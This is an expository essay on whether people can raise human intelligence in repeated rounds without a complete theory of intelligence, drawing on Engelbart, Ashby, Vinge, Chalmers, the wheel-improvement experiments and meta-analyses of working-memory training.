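# Raising human intelligence step by step without a complete theory of intelligence

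## The claim and what it assumes

Intelligence augmentation means raising what people can understand and solve, either by giving them better tools and methods, such as writing, arithmetic notation and the computer, or by changing the brain. Since the 1960s some engineers and scientists have argued that people could do this in rounds, keeping each change that makes them more capable and using the added capability to find the next one. This is called bootstrapping. Supporters add that it does not first require a complete theory of intelligence, meaning an account of how thinking works that is detailed enough to design a better mind from it.

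In each round, somebody proposes a change, tests it, keeps it if it helps, and uses the improved ability to search for the next change. The first three steps are ordinary trial and error, which a cook also uses to improve a soup recipe, but a better soup does not make the cook better at inventing soups. The last step turns trial and error into bootstrapping.

In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the American engineer Douglas Engelbart imagined a writing machine with a pen-like reader. At the time, revising a page usually meant retyping it. With Engelbart's machine, the writer would sweep the reader over a line of an old draft, and the machine would type that line in the new one. The writer might then try building new drafts out of pieces of old ones, and would keep working this way if the drafts came faster and could follow more complex lines of thought. Because the working record would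 be easier to change, the writer could also maintain special files that used to be too much trouble, and use them to devise procedures that were previously too complicated to manage. The writer could make each of these changes without anyone knowing how a brain composes a sentence.

Engelbart complained that most people who first considered computers as aids to thought pictured only a "one-pass improvement" rather than a repeating cycle. The Doug Engelbart Institute describes this cycle in whole organisations, where a group that raises its collective IQ also gets better at raising it. Writers on AI use a similar idea. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls improvement recursive when gains from one cycle add to the capacity for further gains, and the system that improves may be a mixture of people, AI agents and computing equipment. The paper also warns that a better component does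 not necessarily make the whole system better at research.

### Native and effective ability

"Smarter" here can mean having more native ability, which is what a person's brain can do without aids, or more effective ability, which is what a person can do with tools, language, methods and training. Engelbart made a similar distinction in *Letter to Vannevar Bush and Program On Human Effectiveness*, where he said that people deal with problems well partly through native intelligence and partly through efficient tools and methods.

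A small experiment by Engelbart's group shows that a tool can change how well a person writes without changing the person's brain. The group tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. The writing was slower and less precise, it got larger when the writer hurried, and writing the passage twice tired the hand. Engelbart then asked what would have happened to record-keeping, calculation and long written argument in a civilisation that had only brick-pencils, and guessed that all of them would have suffered.

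Engelbart accepted the term "intelligence amplification" for the goal, as long as it didn't mean raising native intelligence. In this view, the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system of a trained person with a language, methods and equipment. Engelbart also thought native intelligence probably wasn't what limited most people's intellectual effectiveness.

The distinction matters because evidence about one kind of ability is often weak evidence about the other. A spreadsheet makes an accountant far more productive, but only while the accountant is using it, and this gain is no evidence that anyone can improve the accountant's brain. The loop could in principle run on either kind of gain, but each version needs its own evidence.

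### How much understanding is enough

There are many degrees of understanding between total ignorance and a complete theory of intelligence. People can know that a change works without knowing why. They can know roughly why it works, well enough to guess which similar changes are worth trying. Or they can have the complete theory and derive the improvement from it.

Schools mostly rely on knowing what works. Teachers can give a child certain experiences and then see new comprehension in the child's behaviour, but Engelbart pointed out that nobody could say what happens in between. He did not know whether understanding grows like a garden, where the gardener supplies good conditions and leaves the rest to nature, like a basketball team that slowly knits together through practice, or like a machine that works once its parts are assembled correctly. He argued that work on raising human intelligence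 "need not wait upon the understanding of the mental processes" involved. No existing theory could predict how well a person and a set of tools would perform together, so researchers would have to experiment.

In the same passage, Engelbart also recommends making full use of any theory that explains a group of findings. Bootstrappers therefore claim only that a complete theory doesn't have to come first. This is easy to accept, since people rarely have a complete theory of anything they improve. It is harder to say how much rough understanding each new round requires. If the early rounds need almost none and the later ones need a nearly complete theory, then bootstrapping only postpones the need for the theory.

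### The argument in five premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, recommended setting out speculative arguments as numbered premises, because readers can then see exactly what an opponent has to deny. For bootstrapping the premises are these:

1. Some changes raise people's native or effective ability.
2. People can find such changes without a complete theory of intelligence.
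3. People can tell which changes have helped.
4. The gain from one change makes the next one easier to find.
5. This can continue for enough rounds, with large enough gains, to matter.

If all five premises hold, people can make themselves much more intelligent without first working out how intelligence works. The first three alone still allow improvement by trial and error, but each improvement would be a separate piece of luck. Premise 4 adds the loop, and premise 5 is why the loop matters.

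Premise 1 looks safe for tools but much less safe for the brain. Chalmers raises the possibility that humans sit at a local maximum, with no easy path from minds like ours to better ones, even if better ones are possible. He does not find this very plausible. Still, drugs, implants and edited genes all face this objection, as well as the usual objection to premise 2, that someone who changes an intricate system blindly will break it more often than improve it. Critics can also grant that blind search finds a few easy improvements but argue that finding the rest requires understanding.

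Premise 3 is difficult because improvement is hard to measure. A person can practise a memory game for weeks, score far higher at it, and be no better at anything else. The argument requires far transfer, which is improvement on tasks unlike the ones the person trained on. People may also wrongly believe they have improved. A stranger difficulty is value drift, in which the enhancement itself changes what a person or group cares about. Someone whose aims have changed may judge the procedure a success by standards they would have rejected beforehand.

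Chalmers's own argument concerned machines that design better machines, and its most crucial assumption corresponds to premise 4. This assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, is that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. It fails if cleverer people are not much better at finding ways to make people cleverer. That is possible, since people might get much better at chess or law without getting better at neuroscience or software design.

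Diminishing returns threaten premise 5. In Chalmers's illustration, a 10 per cent increase in intelligence yields only a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Such rounds could continue forever and still leave people only about 21 per cent above where they started. Chalmers expected an enhanced brain to find enhancements that ordinary people cannot, but he also expected the speed and architecture of biological tissue to limit it, so that enhancement with a biological core would be "at best a first stage". If each round takes years or decades, machines may also overtake people while they wait for the results.

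Chalmers calls a method of creating intelligence extendible if people can easily improve it to yield greater intelligence. Biological reproduction constantly produces human-level minds, but it is not obviously extendible, since parents can't produce a genius by getting better at conceiving children. For intelligence to keep rising, each method must either be extendible or help people find another method that is.

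Chalmers shows that the argument doesn't need a definition of intelligence, which matters because many researchers doubt that intelligence is a single thing. The argument instead makes three assumptions. First, some capacity amplifies itself, so that people or machines with more of it can produce systems with proportionately more still. Second, people have some way to make a system with more of this capacity than they have. Third, a capacity that people care about rises along with the self-amplifying one. Chalmers suggests programming ability as the self-amplifying capacity and some specific kind of reasoning as the one that rises with it. The argument still needs evidence that the two capacities rise together, and Chalmers found it easier to believe this about the capacity to do science than about the capacity to be happy.

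### From Ashby to Vinge

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, sketched a machine that would multiply a person's power to select the right answer, much as an engine multiplies the power of the person who stokes it. Ashby had no interest in the "real" nature of intelligence. "We have problems and we want answers," he wrote. He judged intelligence by its results, which is important for the later argument because someone who does that can at least begin on premises 2 and 3 without a theory.

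In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wanted people and computers to think together. Licklider argued that many problems are hard to think through in advance and would be solved faster by intuitive trial and error, with a computer pointing out the flaws. Licklider conceded that machines would probably dominate thinking in the distant future, but expected an interim in which people and computers working closely together made the main intellectual advances. A study group for the US Air Force had guessed that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking alone until 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though Licklider added that the fifteen might be ten or 500.

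Two years later Engelbart turned the loop into a research strategy. People who built their own tools would try it out by pursuing the quickest gains first, then using their added effectiveness to pursue the next. He expected any single improvement to set off a chain of others.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) applied the loop to machines instead of people. He argued that a machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, starting a runaway process that Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought building the first such machine would require understanding more about the human brain, human thought or both. That is far less than a complete theory, but it does mean that some of the study has to come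 before the building.

*The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), makes the best-known case for starting with people instead. Written for a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre, it predicts greater-than-human intelligence and says Vinge would be surprised if this arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It might come in four ways: computers that become aware and superhumanly intelligent, large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user and the computer count as one superhuman mind, and biological improvement of the human intellect. Most people thought only of the first. Vinge called the work on networks and interfaces Intelligence Amplification, or IA, and argued that it was very likely the easier route.

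Vinge observed that IA is already under way, mostly without its developers noticing. Whenever people get better access to information, or better means of passing it to others, they have in some sense gone beyond natural intelligence. He thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test in existence. The central step in his argument is that in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved." People who want to build a mind from nothing must first find out what human beings really are and then make machines that are all of that. People who build up from themselves can skip both tasks because they only have to add to a mind that already works. Vinge also cited precedents from biology, which he admitted were conjectural. The chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith had speculated that living things began as an adjunct to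 a more primitive kind of life based on growing crystals, and the biologist Lynn Margulis had argued that partnership between organisms is the great driving force of evolution.

This is a good argument for premise 2, but it gives much less support to premise 4. For that premise, Vinge mainly remarks that there seems to be no reason why greater intelligences should not create still greater ones, and faster. The workstation example concerns only effective ability, and a written test measures something different when the candidate is allowed to bring a computer.

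The comparison with AI is also weaker now. Vinge assumed that the builders of intelligent machines would first have to find out what people are. Chalmers noted that evolution produced human intelligence without forethought, and he expected that AI might come from artificial evolution or from machine learning, where a program improves through exposure to data. Today's leading AI systems did come from machine learning, and their makers had no complete theory of the mind, so both approaches can proceed without one. The remaining advantage of Vinge's approach is that it starts with a mind that already works, though it also starts with that mind's limits.

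Vinge was clear that people could not do everything without theory. His essay proposes direct links between computers and brains, which would need hardly any theory at low speed but a great deal at high speed. For a slow link, even one of 100 bits per second, surgeons might not have to choose the target neurons precisely, because the brain is flexible enough to learn the connection. A link into the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to know the fine structure of vision and place a huge web of electrodes very precisely. Adding such a channel to the brain's existing ones would be even harder.

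Vinge had originally hoped that intelligence amplification (IA) would also be the safer approach, but had given up that hope by the end of the essay. One of Vinge's informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge also worried that millions of years of evolution have made humans treat competition as deadly, and that a mind built from scratch might therefore be much kinder than an amplified human one.

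## How a system can be improved without being understood

Premise 2 requires finding improvements without a theory. The obvious way to do this is by trial and error, which includes undoing changes that don't help. In his paper on intelligence amplifiers, Ashby works out how far this method can go and why it can take far too long.

### Ashby's amplifier

For Ashby, solving a problem meant selecting the right answer from a set of possible ones. Even an intelligence test for small children fits this description. An examiner shows a child a toy car, a dog and a shoe, hides the dog under a cover and asks what is there. The child has to pick one word out of all the words it knows.

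Coming up with possible answers is easier than picking out the right ones. A child who doodles with mathematical symbols will sooner or later write a true equation, but will write false ones just as readily. As the child learns mathematics, the false ones stop, so the child writes fewer equations and becomes more selective. Ashby thought people should admire geniuses for how well they reject bad ideas rather than for having new ones, which anyone can get in large numbers from the random noise of a vacuum tube.

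Ashby argued that a machine that selects answers can do better than its designer, even though the designer decided what it would select, because selection can happen in two stages. A gardener who wants the stones out of some soil chooses a sieve, and the sieve then separates the stones. The second selection can be much larger than the first. Ashby measured both in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. If a man knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, and decides to call Green, he has made a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits, since 2^15.6 is about 50,000.

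Ashby had a working example, a machine called the Homeostat. It had four boxes of components that acted on one another, and four needles that Ashby wanted to rest at the centre. He did not work out which settings would do this. He supplied about 300,000 combinations from a table of random numbers, and a mechanism that switched between them until the needles were stable at the centre. If a bystander reset the boxes at random, the machine would start switching again until the needles settled, often on a combination that Ashby had never considered.

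The designer still has to specify what counts as success. Ashby imagined a machine that would search for a social arrangement with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income of £500 a year. The machine would stop at the first arrangement that met these conditions, however bad it was in other ways. Someone who wants to select for intelligence has the same problem.

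### Twenty settings

Suppose a research group has 20 yes-or-no choices about how it works, such as whether to meet every morning and whether to write down a prediction before each experiment. The group wants the combination that lets it solve the most problems, and each test takes a week. If it can only judge complete combinations, testing all 2^20 (1,048,576) of them would take about 20,000 years.

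Now suppose that the choices don't affect one another. The group measures its current way of working for a week, changes one setting, and measures again. It keeps the change or reverses it, then moves on to the next setting. After the first measurement it needs only 20 tests, which take less than five months. The members may never find out why the morning meeting helps.

Ashby gives the general rule that if a system has n parts with k positions each, searching through whole combinations takes up to k^n trials, while searching part by part takes kn. For the research group, kn is 40 because the formula counts both positions of every setting, but the group needs only 20 trials because it compares each change with what it already does. Ashby's own example has 1,000 parts with 100 positions each. At one test per second, searching part by part takes a little over a day. Searching through whole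 combinations would be hopeless even at a million tests per microsecond.

Most real systems fall between these extremes. If the group's 20 settings form five clusters of four, and settings interact only within their own cluster, the group has to test 16 combinations per cluster, or 80 in all, which would take about a year and a half. But the group has to know which settings belong together, and knowing that already requires a little theory.

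Interactions between changes can also hide an improvement. For example, written plans might waste time unless the group reviews them every Friday, and the reviews might waste time without written plans. Someone who tests one change at a time will undo both and never discover that they work together. The group is then stuck at a small local maximum, of the kind Chalmers considered for human minds.

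Ashby described other ways to shorten a search. Often a small change in a setting makes only a small change in the result, so the searcher can move step by step towards better results without trying everything. The searcher can also search a model instead of the real system. The astronomers Le Verrier and Adams found Neptune this way in a few months with pencil and paper, while a search by telescope might have taken a lifetime. Earlier problems also give hints about later ones. In one of Ashby's examples, knowing how the good answers cluster cuts the average search from about 3.6 trials to about 2.4.

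A smooth response helps a search even if nobody can explain it, but models and hints from earlier problems are forms of knowledge. Le Verrier and Adams, for example, needed Newton's theory of gravity to calculate where Neptune would be. Ashby's searchers therefore use understanding to shorten the search, though they can begin with very little of it.

In place of a theory, the method needs something to change, a quick test, parts that people can judge separately or nearly so, and a way to undo mistakes. If the group had to wait a year to see whether each change had worked, 20 tests would take 20 years, and detecting small gains would take even longer because the group would have to repeat each test. If half of the changes do harm and nobody can reverse them, they may cancel out all the group's gains.

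### The wheel experiment

In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether people could improve a device over several generations without coming to understand it. Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* describes the experiment. The device was a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track. Each of its four spokes held a weight that could be moved closer to the hub or the rim. A student had five attempts to make the wheel faster. The next student saw the previous student's last two arrangements and then had five attempts. The researchers ran 14 of these chains, with five students in each.

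Average speed rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth. The fastest possible wheel would have reached 154, so the chains closed more than two-thirds of the gap. After their attempts, the students predicted which wheel in a pair would be faster, and later students were no better at this than earlier ones. In another 14 chains, the students could also pass on a written theory, but this did not noticeably speed up the improvement.

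Each weight had 12 possible positions, so there were 20,736 possible wheels, and a chain had only 25 attempts. Blind guessing would rarely do so well. The students couldn't explain the wheel, but they had some idea of which changes were worth trying. Olivier Morin, a researcher who was not involved, told Scientific American that learners "do not tinker at random", and pointed out that the students had avoided arrangements that were bad for both acceleration and speed.

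Critics have questioned the test of understanding more than the speeds. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* explains why Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon repeated the experiment. For each pair of wheels, Derex's students could answer that there was no difference, but this answer was always wrong. The Lyon group suspected that students had lost marks because they expected it to be right about a third of the time. The group built a similar wheel, removed that option and wrote longer tests. This time, understanding rose along with speed.

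Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) repeated the wheel experiment again, with 90 people in Gothenburg, in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. The wheels got faster, as before. Scores on the paired-wheels test rose only slightly and were unrelated to wheel speed. But the theories that participants wrote for their successors improved over the first four generations, and people with better theories tended to build faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the original test was flawed, because participants had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing them.

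Three laboratories have now found that the wheel gets faster, but the claim that participants' understanding does not improve looks doubtful. Derex and Boyd, in *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, wrote that they had never claimed that reasoning plays no role, only that improvement is not necessarily tied to how much individuals understand. That weaker claim is enough for bootstrapping. Nobody began with a theory of the wheel, and participants learned whatever they came to understand by tinkering with it or from someone else who had. Their understanding was also rough, as when one person in Gothenburg wrote that the wheel goes faster if it gains momentum early from weight placed mostly on one spoke.

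All three groups tested mainly university students, who had presumably met some physics at school. Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes a study of people who depend on what they make. Jacob Harris and Brian Wood spent several months with the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in north-central Tanzania, and interviewed 64 skilled bow-makers aged 15 to 77. They asked, for example, whether an arrow would fly faster, slower or the same if the string sat farther from the bow. The bow-makers only partly understood how a bow works. Older men knew no more than younger ones, and no group of experts stood out. Yet Hadza hunters kill a wide range of prey with these bows. Some design features seemed to follow custom more than performance, which is likely when people copy a whole bow without knowing which parts matter.

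Trial and error can also stall, even when the test is fair. Saral, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, asked 480 people to feed nine virtual plants with coloured nutrients. The best solution was to give every plant one unit of blue, the cheapest nutrient. Half saw grey plants and half saw coloured ones, though the plants' colours had no effect on the score. Scores rose by about 17 points per generation with grey plants, but the researchers found no significant rise over four generations with coloured ones. The most common solution in the coloured group was to match the nutrients to each flower's colour, using blue and red together for purple, which cost about five times as much as the best solution.

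The people with coloured plants were as likely as the others to copy a high-scoring predecessor, but they tried fewer different solutions, apparently because matching the colours looked right. Similarly, Derex noticed that students who inherited a theory about one aspect of the wheel tended to neglect the other and "get stuck with a partially correct solution". A plausible theory can therefore be worse than none, and nearly everyone has one about what makes people clever.

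The wheel is also about the easiest case possible. It rolls down the track in around half a minute, a timer measures the result, and a bad arrangement does no harm.

### Animal breeding and neural networks

For thousands of years, farmers improved their animals by breeding from the best ones, without knowing that genes existed. Gregor Mendel's experiments on heredity went largely unnoticed until 1900, and by then breeders had already produced dairy cattle, racehorses and lapdogs. Even Charles Darwin, who learned a great deal from pigeon breeders, got the mechanism of heredity wrong.

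Breeders had most of what they needed for trial and error. Their animals varied, and a farmer could weigh a fleece or measure a cow's milk, and didn't have to breed from animals that turned out badly. Ashby added that stockbreeders progress much faster when animals with slightly different traits have only slightly different genes. But each test took a generation, and breeders got only what they tested for. People who bred dogs for flat faces ended up with dogs that struggle to breathe.

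With people, breeding is unacceptable as well as slow, since its way of undoing a mistake is to stop somebody from having children. (Selecting embryos by polygenic scores, which predict a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants, is a modern relative of breeding that also works without knowing what each variant does.)

A neural network, the kind of program behind today's leading AI systems, has a huge number of adjustable values, which are set by training rather than by hand. During training, a computer runs the network on some examples, measures how wrong the answers are, and calculates whether slightly increasing each value would make the error larger or smaller. It then adjusts every value slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process many times. The research group with 20 settings had to spend a week on each one, whereas here a single calculation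 indicates which way to adjust every value. This procedure depends on the smooth response that Ashby described. Engineers know exactly how the training procedure works, but have only a partial account of how the finished network arrives at its answers.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) gives an example from the board game Go. People had learned the game over a long history of play, and the program AlphaGo began with a large store of human games. Less than two years later, its successor AlphaGo Zero began with no human games, played against itself, and became far better than any human in three days.

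Go is ideal for improving a system without understanding it, because a computer can determine with certainty who won, start another game immediately, and lose any number of games without harm. Human thinking has no result as clear as a win or a loss, and nobody can calculate which way to adjust each connection in a living brain. The success of neural networks is therefore only weak evidence that people can improve themselves in the same way.

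### Ted Chiang's objections

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued against this line of thought in his 2021 New Yorker essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*. Olsen explains in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* that Chiang's main target was the idea that programs could endlessly design better versions of themselves. His objections also apply to people, in some ways better than they do to programs.

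Chiang thought that anyone who hopes to raise a system's intelligence without understanding it must be picturing hidden "intelligence knobs" that only need to be found, and he saw few candidates for them. In *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, the blogger cowtrix replies that the main one is computing power. Developers can make a network more capable by giving it more computing power, without understanding what has changed inside. This is a fair answer for AI, but cowtrix concedes that it doesn't help with people, who can't attach a second brain to their own.

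The history of breeding offers a better answer. Farmers bred from the cows that gave the most milk, which shifted many small causes at once without identifying any of them. So not knowing which causes to adjust doesn't rule out improvement, as long as there is some variation and a way to test it. Effective ability offers plenty of both, because people can try new tools and methods and drop the ones that don't help. Chiang's doubt is more serious for native ability, because a breeder can choose from a whole herd, while someone who wants to improve their own brain has only one and may not be able to undo a change.

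Chiang also rejected the assumption that a person with an IQ of 300 could work out how to raise someone else's IQ from 300 to 350. The same doubt applies to Chalmers's proportionality thesis. The numbers are only illustrative, because IQ scores compare people with one another, and Ashby noted that testers had found few people above 150 and none above 200.

cowtrix suggests smaller steps. If 350 seems out of reach, 301 may not, and the person could repeat that step fifty times. This makes each round easier to believe in, but also harder to check, since a single person's score can easily move by more than a point from one test to the next. The suggestion also takes for granted that the fiftieth step will be as large as the first.

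A more direct reply is that the person with an IQ of 300 can use trial and error. This takes candidates and a good test, but it doesn't require knowing how to produce an IQ of 350, just as the students did not need to know the mechanics of a rolling wheel. However, if the search is blind, a brilliant searcher finishes it no sooner than an average one, because each test takes the same time for both. Greater intelligence speeds up the next round only if the searcher uses it to find better candidates, invent a quicker test or see which parts can be judged separately. That can save an enormous amount of time, as when 20 tests replaced a million, but it works by adding understanding. Premises 2 and 4 are therefore in tension, because a smarter searcher can add less to a search that requires less understanding.

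Chiang's other objection was that a single mind doesn't improve itself in this way. De Vries, in *Until Its Time Comes*, mostly agrees with him that recursive self-improvement happens "at the level of human civilization as a whole", but points out that AI develops inside that civilisation too, with researchers and data from all over the world. The AI researcher François Chollet argued similarly in 2017 that intelligence is always part of a broader system. MIRI replied that it makes little practical difference whether a capable system consists of one agent or a hundred, as long as it behaves from the outside as if it had coherent goals.

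The experiments mostly support Chiang on this point. No single student produced the improvement in a chain of wheels. Robert Boyd, one of Derex's co-authors, described to Scientific American an earlier study in which people built virtual totem poles. People who could learn from others had an advantage over people who worked alone, and it grew as the task became more complicated. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of such experiments, reports that improvements are more likely to accumulate in larger or partially connected groups, and when people can teach one another or use language.

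Supporters of bootstrapping can accept all of this, since Engelbart already wanted groups to run the loop. But they have to give up the idea of one enhanced person who pulls away from everybody else, and accept that the long history of civilisation is mostly one of rising effective ability. A Hadza boy who copies his elders ends up with a far better bow than he could have invented alone, but this doesn't mean he was born with a better brain than his ancestors.

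## How to tell that someone has become smarter

Derex's students could measure their progress by timing a wheel as it rolled down a track, but intelligence has no equally direct test. This is a serious problem when a group works without a theory, because only the test can show which changes to keep. If useless changes raise test scores, the group will keep them and build the next round on them.

Engelbart had once favoured controlled experiments with specially trained subjects, but by 1962 he preferred to let four to six people improve their own programming tools and see what happened. He expected any progress to be noticeable without refined measurement, because the group would finish a working program sooner or find the flaws in an existing one faster. If no gains were obvious "after a year or so", he thought the group should start using more scientific methods.

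This is sensible when the gains are large, because people can tell without a controlled trial that, for example, an ordinary pencil is better than one tied to a brick. People are much worse at noticing small gains, and programmers have even misjudged whether an AI assistant was speeding them up or slowing them down. Engelbart also wanted the group to know which of two competing changes was more valuable. That is harder than knowing whether either one works, because the difference between two good tools is usually smaller than the difference between having one of them and having none.

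### How many people a test needs

Testers scale IQ scores so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary, is 15. About two-thirds of people then score between 85 and 115.

Suppose researchers give one group a treatment and compare its average score with that of an untreated group. The averages will differ a little even if the treatment does nothing. Researchers usually count a difference as significant only if luck would produce one that large less than 5 per cent of the time. They also usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gain, which they call 80 per cent power. To meet both standards, they need about 16/d² people in each group, where d is the gain in standard deviations.

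The 16 comes from a short calculation. With n people in each group, luck makes the difference between the averages vary with a standard deviation of √(2/n). A difference is significant if it is at least 1.96 times this amount. For 80 per cent of trials to find a significant difference, the true gain, d, has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times this amount. So d = 2.8 × √(2/n), which gives n = 15.7/d².

Detecting a gain of half a standard deviation, or 7.5 IQ points, therefore takes 64 people per group. Detecting a gain of a tenth of a standard deviation, or 1.5 points, takes about 1,600. If Engelbart had compared six people who had new tools with six who did not, the rule suggests that he could have reliably detected only gains of about 1.6 standard deviations or more, or 24 points on an IQ test.

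Small gains matter to bootstrapping because they might add up. Ten changes worth 1.5 points each would together lift an average person above roughly 84 per cent of the population, but testing them one at a time would take about 32,000 people. The group could instead test all ten together with only 16 people in each arm of the trial, because the combined gain is so large. It would then know that the bundle works, but not which parts are useless or harmful.

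Some designs need fewer people. Researchers can test everyone beforehand and adjust for their starting scores. If the first score has a correlation of 0.8 with the second, the number of people needed per group falls from 1,600 to fewer than 600. Studies of tools can need even fewer, because the same person can work both with and without the tool. Five programmers could do 128 tasks between them, half with the tool and half without, and the rule would then apply to tasks instead of people. This doesn't work for a lasting change to the brain, because people can't undo it between tasks.

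Luck also produces false successes. If a group tests 40 useless changes at the usual 5 per cent significance level, it should expect about one to look like an improvement and another to look like a setback. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, repeat a warning from a textbook by Schmidt and Hunter, who used 30 simulated studies of whether satisfied workers are more committed to their employers. A computer drew every result from the same underlying correlation, with about 40 people per study, and assigned the organisations' characteristics at random. Even so, 19 of the studies found a significant link and 11 did not. The link appeared in 83 per cent of the studies of large organisations but only half of those of small ones, and a reader who didn't know the data were simulated could easily invent a theory to explain the difference.

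### Practice, coaching and expectation

Even a large and reliable rise in scores may have nothing to do with ability, and the simplest cause is practice. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* reports average gains from several meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. People who take the same test twice gain 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations, or about six IQ points. They gain a little over three points on an alternate version, but almost as much as on the identical test if the questions differ only on the surface. Some of the gain remains several years later.

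Practice gains can be much larger than this. In *Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, 203 people took a broad test of mental ability three times, and their scores rose by about ten IQ points each time. Someone who had tried a new diet between sessions could easily have credited the diet with the improvement. However, one large meta-analysis found that scores levelled off at about the third attempt, according to *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects*.

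Teaching to the test adds to the problem. Scharfen, Jansen and Holling (2018) cite a meta-analysis of 75 samples in which practice gains were larger when people received coaching before the second attempt. A coach can teach someone the usual tricks behind pattern puzzles in an afternoon, and the person will then solve more puzzles. The score was only useful because it predicted how people would do on problems they hadn't been prepared for, and coaching makes it a worse predictor.

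People may also do better because they expect to. Cosmos' *Is brain training a sham?* describes how the psychologist Cyrus Foroughi and colleagues recruited students with two flyers. One advertised a study of "brain training and cognitive enhancement" and said training could raise intelligence. The other offered course credit and gave no purpose. Both groups did the same hour of training. The next day, students who had answered the first flyer scored the equivalent of five to ten IQ points higher than before, while the others did not improve. The flyers may have attracted different kinds of people as well as creating different expectations, but either way the training was not the cause. *Placebo effects in cognitive training* (2016), by Foroughi's group, advises researchers to account for such effects before claiming that a treatment works.

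A passive control group, which takes the test twice and does nothing in between, lets researchers subtract the effect of practice. To account for expectation, they also need an active control group, which spends the same time on something that seems equally promising, as patients in a drug trial take a dummy pill. Neither solves the problem of coaching. If the treatment resembles the test, the treated group will score higher without being any smarter, so researchers have to look for far transfer, which is improvement on tasks unlike the treatment.

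### Working-memory training

Researchers have looked hardest for far transfer in working-memory training. Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind briefly and work with it, as in mental arithmetic. People with better working memory also tend to have higher fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on earlier knowledge. If working memory limits reasoning, exercising it might raise intelligence even without a theory of how reasoning works.

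The best-known exercise is the dual n-back. The player watches a square jump around a grid while listening to a series of letters, and has to respond whenever the position or the letter matches the one n steps earlier. As the player improves, the program raises n.

Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported the first success with this exercise in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (2008). Young adults trained for about 25 minutes a day for 8, 12, 17 or 19 days. They then did better than untrained people on a test of abstract puzzles that looked nothing like the exercise, and those who had trained longer gained more. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* puts the effect at 7 per cent of the variation in puzzle scores. Bootstrappers would hope for this kind of result, in which an inexpensive exercise raised general reasoning and more training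 raised it further.

The study was weak, though, because the 12-day, 17-day and 19-day training groups had only 11, 8 and 7 members, people were not assigned to groups at random, and the control groups did no training. In *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* (2013), Todd Thompson and colleagues gave young adults 20 sessions of either dual n-back or, in an active control group, tracking moving objects. Both groups became much better at their own exercise and were still better six months later. Neither improved on any other test, including those of working memory.

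Dozens of further studies followed, with mixed results. *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (Au et al., 2015) pooled 20 of them and found a small benefit, but critics objected that some of the studies had only passive control groups.

Rodas, Asimakopoulou and Greene (2024), in *Can we enhance working memory?*, separated the gains from working-memory training by how closely each test resembled the training exercise. Trained people gained 1.14 standard deviations more than controls on tests very similar to the exercise, 0.18 more on other tests of working memory, and 0.007 more on tests of fluid intelligence. The last figure is about a tenth of an IQ point, and the margin of error excluded an average gain of more than about 1.8 points. Longer training did not produce larger gains in working memory, and studies with larger working-memory gains did not find larger gains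 in intelligence.

These studies averaged about 41 people per training group. By the 16/d² rule, a study of that size can reliably detect only gains of about nine IQ points or more. If the researchers compare only final scores, a difference has to reach about six and a half points to count as significant. So when a true gain of one or two points produces a significant result, the study exaggerates the gain several times over, and someone who reads only about the successes will think training works much better than it does.

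Gobet and Sala combined meta-analyses of memory training, video games, music lessons, chess and exercise games. Far transfer averaged 0.12 standard deviations before corrections, and zero once they counted only studies with active control groups and corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish successes more often than failures. They found transfer to closely related tasks, but concluded that far transfer does not exist.

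The latest meta-analysis, *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), is slightly more encouraging. It distinguishes span training, in which people only remember lists, from updating training such as n-back, in which they must keep revising what they remember. Training on one kind of memory task improved performance on the other by an average of 0.146. On tests of other abilities, including intelligence, mathematics and processing speed, updating training produced a gain of 0.12, while span training produced almost none (0.008). That difference fell just short of statistical significance.

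Gobet and Sala also found 0.12 before their corrections. Fu and colleagues did not require active control groups, so expectation could account for some or all of the gain. Even if the whole gain is real, it is less than two IQ points, and a single experiment would need about 1,100 people per group to detect it reliably.

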